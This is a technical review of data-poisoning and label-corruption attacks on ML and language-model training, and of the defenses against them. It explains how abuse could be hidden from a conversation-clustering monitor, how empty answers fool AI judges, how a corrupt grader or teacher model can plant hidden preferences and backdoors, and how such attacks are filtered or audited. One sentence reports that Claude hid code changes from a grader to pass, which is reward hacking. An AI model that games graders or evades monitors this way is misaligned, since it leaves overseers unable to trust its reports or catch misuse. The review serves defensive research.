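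Attackers who know how a filter works can design data to pass it. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that got past a malware detector's "sphere defense", a filter that discards points too far from the centre of their class. The attack succeeded 91% of the time with 15% of the data contaminated. Developers of open language models publish their data sources and filtering tools, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that attackers could use this information to get past the filters, though nobody has measured how much it would help them.

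### Clusters of conversations

AI companies now use clustering to monitor how people use their models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system, in which a model summarizes each conversation, an encoder turns the summary into numbers, and k-means groups the results. Another model writes a title and description for each group. The system found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

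Nobody appears to have published a poisoning attack on a system like this, but the arithmetic of k-means shows roughly how much data one might take. In the example with points on a line, the attacker added 30 points to a group of 100. If Clio sorted a million conversations into 5,000 groups of about 200, the same proportion would be 60 conversations, or 0.006% of the total. A small share of all the data can be a large share of one group. Similarly, corrupting 0.5% of preference labels was enough to reverse a reward model on prompts with a trigger.

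An attacker may be able to hide abusive conversations without moving a cluster boundary. Clio can also give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5 and average the scores within a group. If 200 abusive conversations score 5 and the attacker adds 600 harmless ones on the same topic that score 1, the group's average drops to 2. An analyst who starts with the highest averages might never reach that group.

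Other features of Clio make an attack harder. The attacker can't place points directly, because a model summarizes each conversation and the encoder processes only the summary. If Clio analyzes a random tenth of all conversations, the attacker needs about ten times as many to add the same number of points. Anthropic also takes no automatic action based on clusters alone, so a person reviews a suspicious group before anyone loses an account. That review protects innocent users from an attacker who tries to get them banned, but it doesn't catch abuse that never forms a suspicious group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could hide harmful behavior, and that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse.

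Differential privacy might limit the damage. *Urania* (2025) uses it to group chatbot conversations, adding random noise so that no single conversation can affect the result much. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding one conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε), where a smaller ε means more noise. For k conversations, the factor is exp(kε). With ε at 0.1, an attacker with 60 conversations could make a chosen result at most about 400 times as likely, which is already a weak limit. With ε at 1, there is effectively no limit. Adding enough noise to stop 60 conversations from steering the result would also blur small groups, including any that would reveal a network of abusive accounts.

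## Does an AI judge remove the labels or only hand them to another model?

Using an AI judge hands the labeling to another model, so an attacker who wants to corrupt the labels has to influence that model, its instructions or the text it reads.

### Principles in place of raters

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed the method at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles in plain English. One tells the judge to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The method has four steps:

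1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticizes its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times per prompt.
2. The researchers train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.
3. This model writes two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. Another model, the judge, reads both answers along with a random principle and says which is better.
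4. The researchers train a reward model on these verdicts, mixed with 135,296 human verdicts about which answers are more helpful. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

People still gave 43% of the verdicts, so the method left a large label channel open.

The judge gives a probability p that one answer is better, instead of a plain choice. From this the reward model learns a score gap of log( p / (1 − p) ), the same gap it would learn if a share p of human raters preferred that answer. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. That caps the target gap at log 1.5 = 0.41, whereas a probability of 99% would allow 4.6. The cap also limits the gap that a corrupted judge can create, but it doesn't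 change which answer the judge prefers.

### How far AI verdicts have spread

Anthropic now uses models at many points in training. When it published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which can help train later versions. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also describes training Claude on model-written documents that fit the constitution.

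AI models also check the finished model. Model reports on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describe a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model grades another's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. In a test for misleading behavior, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions.

AI verdicts are now routine at Anthropic, but human feedback hasn't disappeared. The same reports list user feedback among the possible sources of training data. They don't give the split between human and AI verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the training still depends on human labels.

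### What the attacker loses and gains

Bribes, threats and rented accounts can corrupt a human rater but are useless against a model. The attacker has four other ways in:

- The judged text: anyone who can influence an answer can include words aimed at the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes JudgeDeceiver, which searches automatically for text that sways the verdict. It also describes the Emoji Attack, which breaks up words in a harmful answer with emojis so that the judge fails to recognize the harm.
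- The judge's instructions: altering one of the 16 principles would affect about 11,400 of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, or 3.6% of all those behind the reward model. One rater in a team of 40 handles about 2.5%. The attacker needs only one edit, but also needs access to the developer's files.
- The judge's weights: a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor before delivery, as with encoders.
- The judge's training data: a reward model is itself a judge, and corrupted labels can reverse it, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack.

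Attackers can deceive human raters with text and instructions too, but they can practice on an AI judge. If the judge is a public model, they can run their own copy and try thousands of wordings before submitting one, and nobody else will see the failed attempts.

### A colon in place of an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness of this kind when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the correct answer and the assistant's response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer. During training, the assistant's responses shrank to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

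The researchers then tested 12 judges on five sets of questions. They used ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space and a colon, so a judge was wrong whenever it accepted one. The table gives error rates for eight of the judges on one of the five sets, which covers many subjects.

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 66.2% | 79.7% |
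| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These rates explain the collapse. Suppose an assistant gets half the questions right and the judge grades its attempts correctly. The assistant earns an average reward of 0.50 for trying to answer, but 0.69 for writing only "Solution", because the larger Qwen model accepted that word 69% of the time. Training then favors the empty answer. The assistant can find this weakness by trial and error, without an outsider submitting anything.

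A similar problem has occurred in recent commercial training. According to Anthropic's model reports, Claude sometimes hid code changes from the automated grader to pass.

Larger judges weren't always safer, as the two Qwen models show. A likely reason, described in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, is that judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of grading the response, and larger models do so more. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the question from the judge's prompt made the attack much less effective.

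The weakness was also fairly easy to repair. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, rejected nearly all the empty responses, although none of the ten had been in its training data, and it still agreed closely with human graders. But a larger version accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on another set of questions, and an attacker could search for a different kind of empty answer.

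### A grader with a second goal

An attacker can also corrupt the judge deliberately. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues studied an attacker inside an AI lab, either an employee or a misaligned model, who controls the judge and some of the prompts. The official goal of training is to make an assistant more concise, but the attacker also wants it to favor turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom.

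The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 500 prompts. Separate parts of the reward favored short answers and coherent ones, and a hidden part added a point for praising the target and subtracted one for criticizing it. Some prompts gave the assistant a reason to mention the target, because this attack, like Baumgärtner and colleagues', needs existing behavior to amplify.

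Replacing 25% of the prompts, or 125, was enough to raise how often the model chose the target over an alternative, from about 20% of the time in the original model to more than 40% in the trained one. But the favoritism was often shallow. By the end of training, the model had started naming turkeys as its favorite animal, but not the United Kingdom as its favorite country.

Defenders could look for the unusual prompts. A filter that compared each prompt's meaning with that of clean prompts caught 68% of the unusual prompts about turkeys and wrongly flagged 1% of other prompts. No filter caught more than 11% of the handwritten prompts about the United Kingdom. The assistant became less likely to choose the United Kingdom after filtering, but removing a random tenth of the data had about the same effect, so the drop may not depend on which prompts the filters removed.

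The researchers required the attack to preserve the model's general abilities in order to count as hidden, but scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. They also wrote the hidden reward themselves, so the experiment shows that a corrupt grader can pursue two goals at once, but not that a misaligned model would do so unprompted.

### One judge, every verdict

A corrupt annotator affects only their own share of the labels, whereas a flaw in a single judge can affect all of them. Suppose 40 raters share the work equally, and each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. On average, corrupt raters then give 5% of the verdicts. The average is the same if one judge with a 5% chance of being corrupt gives all the verdicts, but the chance that an attacker controls more than half of them rises from less than one in a quadrillion to 5%.

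A flawed judge also tends to repeat its mistake on the same kind of input, which does more damage than scattered errors. But a developer who finds the flaw can repair the judge and regrade everything, which would be slow and expensive with human graders.

Asking the same judge several times helps little, as with a model voting on its own answers. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting didn't reliably stop their attack and sometimes made it more effective. Bai and colleagues got a more robust reward model by varying the principle from one comparison to the next, but the same model still applied all 16 principles.

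Combining different judges works if they make different mistakes, but the empty responses fooled models from several companies. On the questions in the table, the larger Qwen model accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, the larger Llama model 73% and GPT-4o 29%. Even if their errors were independent, a majority of the three would accept it 61% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o alone. A panel of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 would accept it about 1% of the time, because two of its members rarely make this mistake.

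Requiring all three judges to agree is stricter. The first panel would then accept "Thought process:" 14% of the time if the errors were independent, and up to 29% if the judges failed on the same questions. Zhao and colleagues' error rates don't show how much the failures overlap. A panel that must be unanimous also rejects some correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 95% of them, all three accept only 86%.

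As with encoders, using judges from different suppliers protects better against a backdoor planted by only one supplier, but the judges may have learned from the same source. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most easily fooled judges in the test, labeled the 160,000 ordinary examples used to train Master-RM. Master-RM mostly didn't inherit that weakness, perhaps because those examples contained ordinary answers, but it might inherit a flaw in how Qwen grades ordinary answers.

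### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Models that judge answers often write training data as well, and that data can carry more than anyone can see in it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
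2. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", a copy of the same original model, trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal. Sometimes it now says cats far more often than before.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. If h stands for the model's activations as it reads a prompt x, the instruction shifts h on average by

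v = average[ h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ].

Adding v makes the model favor cats, but it also changes which digits the model picks, in ways specific to that model. A student that starts from the same model can learn to imitate the digits through a similar shift, which also makes it favor cats. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

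This also explains why transfer sometimes fails. A different model represents cats differently, so the same digits don't produce the same shift in it. Some traits don't transfer even between copies of one model. Adding v directly didn't make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the students didn't learn those preferences either.

The effect also depends on how the student trains. LoRA, a cheap training method, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition:

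W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA.

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had found strong effects in models trained through OpenAI's commercial service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

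Even changing the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, can remove most of the effect. With the system prompt used in training, "wolf" appeared in 50% of one student model's answers, compared with about 9% for the original model. With no system prompt, it appeared in 13% of the student's answers.

An attacker therefore needs a suitable trait, favorable training settings, and a teacher and student that share a base model. A company that uses its own model to write training data for a successor may have such a pair. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed to the student, so the trait can be more than a favorite animal. The attacker may not get exactly the intended trait, though. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up a related one instead.

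### Poisoned answers that look harmless

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified the method to work between different models. They instructed a teacher model to love a target and had it write short answers, rather than numbers, in response to about 52,000 ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target or in which an AI judge detected even slight praise for the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for a concise assistant.

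They then tried to clean the data further. One defense used a judge that had seen examples and knew the target, the method and the teacher. Another had a different model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favorite in the relevant category after training on answers written by Gemma 3. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
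|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned answers, even though the same kind of filter had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. The attack survived all 11 defenses in most tests, but paraphrasing greatly weakened the preference for Stalin, and a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples eliminated it in GPT-4.1 Mini.

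Nobody has identified what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subject from their original training text. Open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", gave the strongest results, which fits this suggestion because they leave the teacher more freedom. The steering explanation for subliminal learning seems insufficient here. When the researchers steered a teacher with a vector instead of an instruction, its answers praised the target openly, yet in most settings the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time.

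The attack needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. In the main experiments, every answer came from the poisoned teacher. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered more than the number. Clean answers counteract a change in a general preference, as honest labels counteract label flips that have no trigger. The attack is a realistic threat from someone who supplies a whole dataset, but much less so from someone who can add only a few examples.

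Success also varied with the models and the target. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because it wouldn't adopt the role. When Gemma 3 wrote the data, the preference for Reagan reached 96% in Qwen3 but only 6% in Gemma 4.

Testing the trained model can work better than filtering its data. When the researchers directly questioned models with the pro-Reagan preference, an AI judge flagged something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. They then used a dataset that was half poisoned and half clean to train in a backdoor, which made models favor Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning was much less effective against those models, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never mention Reagan.

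## Does dropping labels help the defender or hurt them?

Dropping labels can both help and hurt the defender. Training an encoder without labels can keep a trigger from becoming tied to the attacker's class. But a defender with no verified labels can't measure how well the finished model works.

### Hiding the labels from the encoder

In ordinary training, the encoder and the classifier on top of it are trained together using the labels, so an attack like BadNets teaches the encoder to detect the trigger, because the trigger predicts the false label. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that pictures with the trigger formed a separate group in such a network's internal representations. When the encoder was instead trained with SimCLR on the same pictures without labels, a picture of a dog with the trigger stayed close to the other dog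 pictures, even if its label was false.

Their defense has three stages:

1. Train an encoder on all the pictures, without labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train only the final layers, using all the labels, including any false ones. Then keep the labels of the 50% of pictures with the lowest loss.
3. Delete the other half of the labels and train the whole network on both halves with semi-supervised learning.

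In stage 2, a dog labeled "cat" still looks like a dog to the encoder, so its label gets a low probability p. The loss is designed so that the classifier doesn't try too hard to fit such labels. With a simplification from Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, and the usual settings, it is

loss = 0.1 · (−log p) + 11.5 · (1 − p).

Under the ordinary loss, −log p, a false label with p = 0.02 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.98 on the label's logit, and an honest one with p = 0.9 produces 0.10. Under the loss considered here, the magnitudes are about 0.32 and 1.05. Unlike in reward model training, the labels that contradict what the model has learned no longer produce the largest gradients.

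The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 2.5% of the pictures in the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack, and 5% in the others.

| Attack | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 100% → 1.0% | 94.9% → 92.4% |
| Blended (a faint second picture) | 98.3% → 1.7% | 94.1% → 92.2% |
| WaNet (a slight warping) | 98.6% → 0.4% | 94.3% → 91.2% |
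| Label-consistent | 99.2% → 0.3% | 94.8% → 91.5% |

The defense needed no trusted set. Most of the protection came from training the encoder without labels in stage 1. When Huang and colleagues trained the encoder with labels and left the other stages unchanged, every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. With a label-free encoder and no filtering, attacks succeeded 5–7% of the time, but accuracy was only about 82%. Stage 3 recovered most of the lost accuracy.

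### Later tests disagree

Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defense. They trained an encoder as the defender would and searched for a trigger, which could cover the whole picture, to make poisoned pictures form a separate group in it. This attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defense and 1.0% with it, probably because the defender's encoder starts from different random values and ends up with different parameters. *LADDER* (2024) describes an attack designed to evade defenses, and decoupling kept the success rates of this attack and the others tested at or below 1.7%. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) also reports success rates below 2% for six attacks.

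Two later papers reported much worse results. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that decoupling stopped BadNets and FLIP, the attack that uses only false labels. But Blended succeeded every time, the label-consistent attack 98% of the time, and CTRL, an attack designed for label-free encoders, 58% of the time. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 83% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, all six succeeded every time.

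It's unclear why the results differ. A higher poisoning rate may partly explain Zhao and Wressnegger's results, since they poisoned 10% of the pictures in most of their attacks, but Xu and colleagues used the same 5% as Huang and colleagues for Blended. Both later teams were promoting rival defenses and may not have set up decoupling as carefully as its inventors did. However, *Training with More Confidence* also promoted a rival defense, and it confirmed the original results. A defender can't rely on the 1% figures without testing the defense on their own data.

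Zhao and Wressnegger's measurements show how stage 2 can fail. In five of the six attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, poisoned pictures made up 10% of the whole dataset but about 20% of the half that kept its labels, so nearly all of them had passed the filter. A low loss means a label is easy to learn, and a poisoned label can be the easiest of all if the encoder has preserved the trigger.

Xu and colleagues point out that relying less on labels doesn't keep the trigger out of the model in a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct. The defense is also slow. Zhao and Wressnegger needed 19 hours to run it on CIFAR-10, compared with half an hour for ordinary training.

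### Replacing the labels with the model's own

One defense is to let a poisoned model label new pictures and then train on those pseudo-labels alone. Pal, Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023), using a model whose backdoor worked 100% of the time. After training on pseudo-labels for clean, unlabeled pictures, the backdoor worked 0.8% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 80.1%.

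The defense depended on the new pictures being clean. When 10% of them carried the trigger, the backdoor still worked every time, because the model labeled those pictures with the attacker's class and then trained on those labels. The backdoor also worked every time when the new pictures were clean but the model relabeled the original, poisoned ones too.

Pal and colleagues therefore altered the original pictures before the model labeled them. Cropping to half the picture and flipping it upside down often hid or distorted the trigger, so the model was less likely to repeat the false label. They report that the alterations helped a great deal, even when some of the unlabeled pictures were poisoned, but no single alteration worked against every trigger.

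They also propose sorting the labeled pictures into ten groups with SimCLR and k-means, then naming each group after its most common label. An attacker who falsifies 10% of the labels will rarely change a group's name. But an attacker may be able to change which pictures are in the group, as with clustering in general.

Attackers can poison unlabeled pictures directly. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, reached average success rates as high as 96.9% this way. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) recommends that attackers put the trigger on pictures that belong to the target class, so that the model gives them the desired pseudo-label. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cites an attack that succeeded 97% of the time with only 0.2% of the data poisoned,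 all of it unlabeled. A defender who scrapes pictures from the web would struggle to rule out such a small amount of poisoned data.

### False labels as evidence

A false label can also help the defender, because it doesn't match the picture. Xu and colleagues use CLIP to measure the mismatch. A picture's score is −log p, where p is the probability CLIP gives its label, so a picture of a dog labeled "banana" scores high. To catch clean-label attacks, they also flag pictures that the suspect model learns unusually quickly. They then retrain the model on the pictures that look clean and make it unlearn the flagged ones. On CIFAR-10, none of 11 attacks then succeeded more than 0.7% of the time.

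This defense works only if CLIP is reasonably good at the task. On photos of house numbers, CLIP was right 13% of the time, and one of the three attacks tested still succeeded every time.

Zhao and Wressnegger find poisoned examples by training a model to be as badly backdoored as possible. They start with the half of the data that an ordinary model finds easiest, because it contains most of the poison. They then repeatedly train a second model on the examples most likely to be poisoned and make it unlearn the rest, until it is good at recognizing poisoned examples and little else. They remove the examples this model picks out and train a normal classifier on what remains. In all their main tests, attacks on the classifier succeeded less than 2% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy.

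Both defenses use the labels that came with the data, even though some are false. A defender who deletes the labels at the start can't compare them with the pictures. Some older detectors also work less well or not at all. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which introduced CTRL, notes that activation clustering can't be applied directly without labels. Even when the researchers supplied labels, this detector failed to find the attacker's class. Another detector caught 63% of triggered pictures after ordinary training but only 28% after label-free training with the same kind of trigger, at the same rate of false alarms.

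### What 299 verified examples can show

A defender also needs labels to test the finished model. The model that He and colleagues trained on its own votes collapsed, and only checking it against the correct answers revealed this.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases, and the defender checks n random cases against verified answers. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in one case in 100, the defender needs 299 examples for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it occurs in one case in 1,000, the defender needs 2,995. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. This assumes that the test cases resemble those the model will be given in use and that the verified answers are right.

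A backdoor violates the first assumption. If the trigger never appears in the test cases, a random audit won't find the backdoor, however large the audit is. If the trigger appears by chance in one case in a million, the defender needs about three million cases for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Random checks work better against a method that has learned the wrong feature. Suppose a probe tracks a professor's opinion instead of the truth, as in Canavan and colleagues' experiments, and the professor is wrong 10% of the time. A random sample of 29 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one where the professor is wrong.

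### One bad example in a hundred

Many defenses use a trusted set to learn what clean data look like. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a few poisoned examples get into that set.

| Defense | What it does | Bad examples added | Result with a clean set → with a corrupted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Finds poisoned pictures | 1 in 100 | Finds 99.95% → 3.1% |
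| MNTD | Finds backdoored models | 10 in 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 → 0.628 |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success 13% → 82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Removes a backdoor | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success 19% → 63% |
| MW-Net | Trains despite false labels | 20 in 100 | Accuracy 91% → 82% |

An attacker may not have to target the trusted set. A single poisoned example was enough to disable the Frequency Detector. If 1% of a large dataset is poisoned and the defender draws a trusted set of 100 examples from it at random, the set has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example.

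Asking people to inspect the examples helps against only some attacks. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned examples with false labels, though they missed some. They did little better than chance at spotting clean-label poison.

Zeng and colleagues' own method picks a clean subset automatically. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, because poisoned data usually follow a different pattern from clean data. In a wide range of tests, the subsets it chose contained no poison. An attacker who knows the method could try to make the poison resemble clean data more closely, though that might also weaken the attack.

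### Labels where the vote is wrong

If a few verified labels help this much, a developer could train mostly without labels and buy some for the examples where they matter most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) tested this with models trained on their own majority answers to math problems.

They measure a label's value by how much it would change the training. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's spread. If A is the list of scores when the correct answer sets the rewards, and Ã is the list when the majority answer does, the value of the label is

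‖A − Ã‖.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem. Five are 12, three are 15, and 15 is correct. With the correct label, each 15 scores +1.29 and each 12 scores −0.77. With the majority answer as the label, the signs are reversed. The value of the correct label, measured as the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores, is 5.7. If all eight answers are wrong, the correct label gives them all a score of zero, and its value drops to 2.8. A correct label is therefore most valuable when the model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives the same wrong one.

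Nobody can calculate this value before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers. One predicts whether the majority answer is right, and CARE trains on the answers it rates most likely to be right. The other predicts the value of a label for each remaining problem. CARE buys the labels with the highest predicted value and discards the other problems.

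The table gives average scores on six sets of math problems.

| Model | No labels | 20% of labels, placed at random | 20% of labels, placed by CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labeling a fifth of the problems gave 88% of the benefit of full labeling for the largest model, but only 55% for the 4-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model, CARE matched full labeling once it had 40% of the labels. Labeling problems at random didn't help, apparently because wrong majority answers on the other problems did too much damage. Models trained only on the randomly labeled problems did better than models that also used the unlabeled ones, so much of CARE's advantage may come from choosing what to discard.

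These budgets leave out some labels. The stated goal is to maximize the performance of the best model version reached during training, and finding that version requires test problems with known answers.

Concentrating the labels probably makes each one more attractive to an attacker, though Wang and colleagues didn't test corrupted labels. With about 17,000 training problems, a 20% budget covers about 3,400 labels per pass through the data. An attacker who controls 5% of those labels controls 170, or 1% of all the problems, and a label on these problems has an unusually large effect. The labels also train the two classifiers, so a false one could affect which majority answers CARE trusts later.

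### Getting chosen for labeling

Buying labels selectively, known as active learning, also gives outsiders a way to influence which examples the developer labels. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, attacked image classifiers that ask for labels on the pictures they are least sure about. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker finds pictures of the target class that the classifier is unsure about.
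2. They add a faint trigger, then try many small changes in noise, blur and brightness, keeping those that make the classifier less sure.
3. The classifier requests labels for these pictures, and an honest person labels them correctly.

The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time when the attacker poisoned 0.5–1% of the unlabeled pool. In a pool of 10,000 pictures, 1% is 100. If the developer labels 1,000 pictures, as in Zhi and colleagues' setup, and all 100 poisoned ones are among them, the attacker's share rises from 1% of the pool to 10% of the newly labeled data. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters, so the attack is much harder against a private model.

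In theory, the worst case is more severe. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that an attacker who can predict the requests may be able to direct all the early ones to corrupted examples.

*Adversarial Learning* (2017) found that choosing some examples at random defeated such attacks with little loss of accuracy, but this helps only when labels are scarce. If the developer buys 100 labels and the attacker has 100 poisoned pictures, choosing half at random cuts the poisoned share of the labeled pictures from 100% to about 50%. If the developer buys 1,000 labels, the 500 pictures chosen for uncertainty can still include all 100 poisoned ones.

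### A proof in place of an answer key

In math, a majority answer can also be checked by formal proof. In Chen, Fu and colleagues' *JURY-RL* (2026), a model answers each problem eight times, and software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, training rewards the responses with that answer, as in TTRL. Nobody has to label the training problems with correct answers.

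The researchers trained three models on 7,500 problems. The largest, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, averaged 43.9 with JURY-RL over nine tests of math, coding and other skills, the same as when they trained it on the correct answers. It averaged 41.4 with majority voting alone and 41.6 with an AI judge. For the other two models, JURY-RL came within 0.4 points of training on correct answers.

When no proof was found and the model was still rewarded for the majority answer, the Qwen2.5 score fell to 34.2, well below the score with ordinary voting. Chen and colleagues instead slightly penalize the majority answer and reward the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose five responses say 12, two say 15 and one says 9. After GRPO rescales the rewards, each 15 gets about +1.2, the 9 gets about −2.3 and each 12 gets close to zero.

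That gives an attacker two possible targets, and the first is the translation. Lean's logic is reliable, but software can translate a problem into a statement that means something else, and Lean may then accept a proof for a wrong answer. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge. An attacker who writes problems could look for wordings that the software mistranslates.

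The other target is the rule for failed proofs. The system already rejected 12% of correct answers. An attacker could make proofs fail more often by submitting problems that are easy to answer but hard to formalize. Training would then favor the second most popular answer even when the majority was right. Chen and colleagues tested neither attack.

JURY-RL also works only where a computer can check the answer, and no proof can establish which of two replies about a landlord and a deposit is more helpful.

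### Defenses that need no labels

Some defenses don't require a verdict on any example. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough agenda from a research organization, considers attackers who want an advanced AI system to be secretly loyal to them, perhaps only after it reads a password. It proposes three protections for AI companies:

- Record all training data in a way that nobody can tamper with, so that an attacker can't slip in untracked examples.
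- Prevent anyone from swapping the model in use for another one.
- Audit the trained model by testing its behavior and examining its internal activity.

A complete record lets a developer search the data after an audit finds something suspicious and trace the bad examples to their source, although it doesn't reveal which examples are poisoned. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently rely on audits alone.

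Since auditors can't test for a password they don't know, Forethought also suggests planting ten other passwords in the model and then training them all out, in the hope that this removes the attacker's password as well. A developer could test this without labels by leaving one planted password out of the removal training and checking whether it still works. But passwords planted by the same team may resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker's, so the test could overstate how well the method removes the attacker's password.

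Another proposal is to train a smaller model on data without the password and look for inputs on which it behaves very differently from the larger model. The comparison needs no labels, but the developer has to know that the smaller model's training data don't contain a password nobody has identified, which in practice means finding a trusted dataset.

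## How do the two kinds of attack compare on one scale?

No single scale reliably ranks the two kinds of attack, because the order depends on whether one measures them by number of examples, share of the data, number of words or number of accomplices. Their channels are easier to compare.

| Channel | Present with labels, without them or both? | Who can reach it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
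| Labels | With; a few usually remain for testing | Raters, labeling firms, users who vote, intruders | Repeat votes, items from a trusted set, identity checks |
| Prompts | Both | Users, and raters who write their own | Content filters; with labels, also a rater who reads the prompt |
| Candidate answers | Both | Mostly the model itself; contributors to public datasets; suppliers of model-written data | A rater, an AI judge or a vote |
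| Scraped pretraining data | Both | Anyone who can post on a website that developers scrape | Text extraction, quality filters, later training |
| Unlabeled pool | Without, or alongside a few labels | Anyone who can post a picture, submit a file or send traffic | Duplicate and outlier filters, a trusted encoder |
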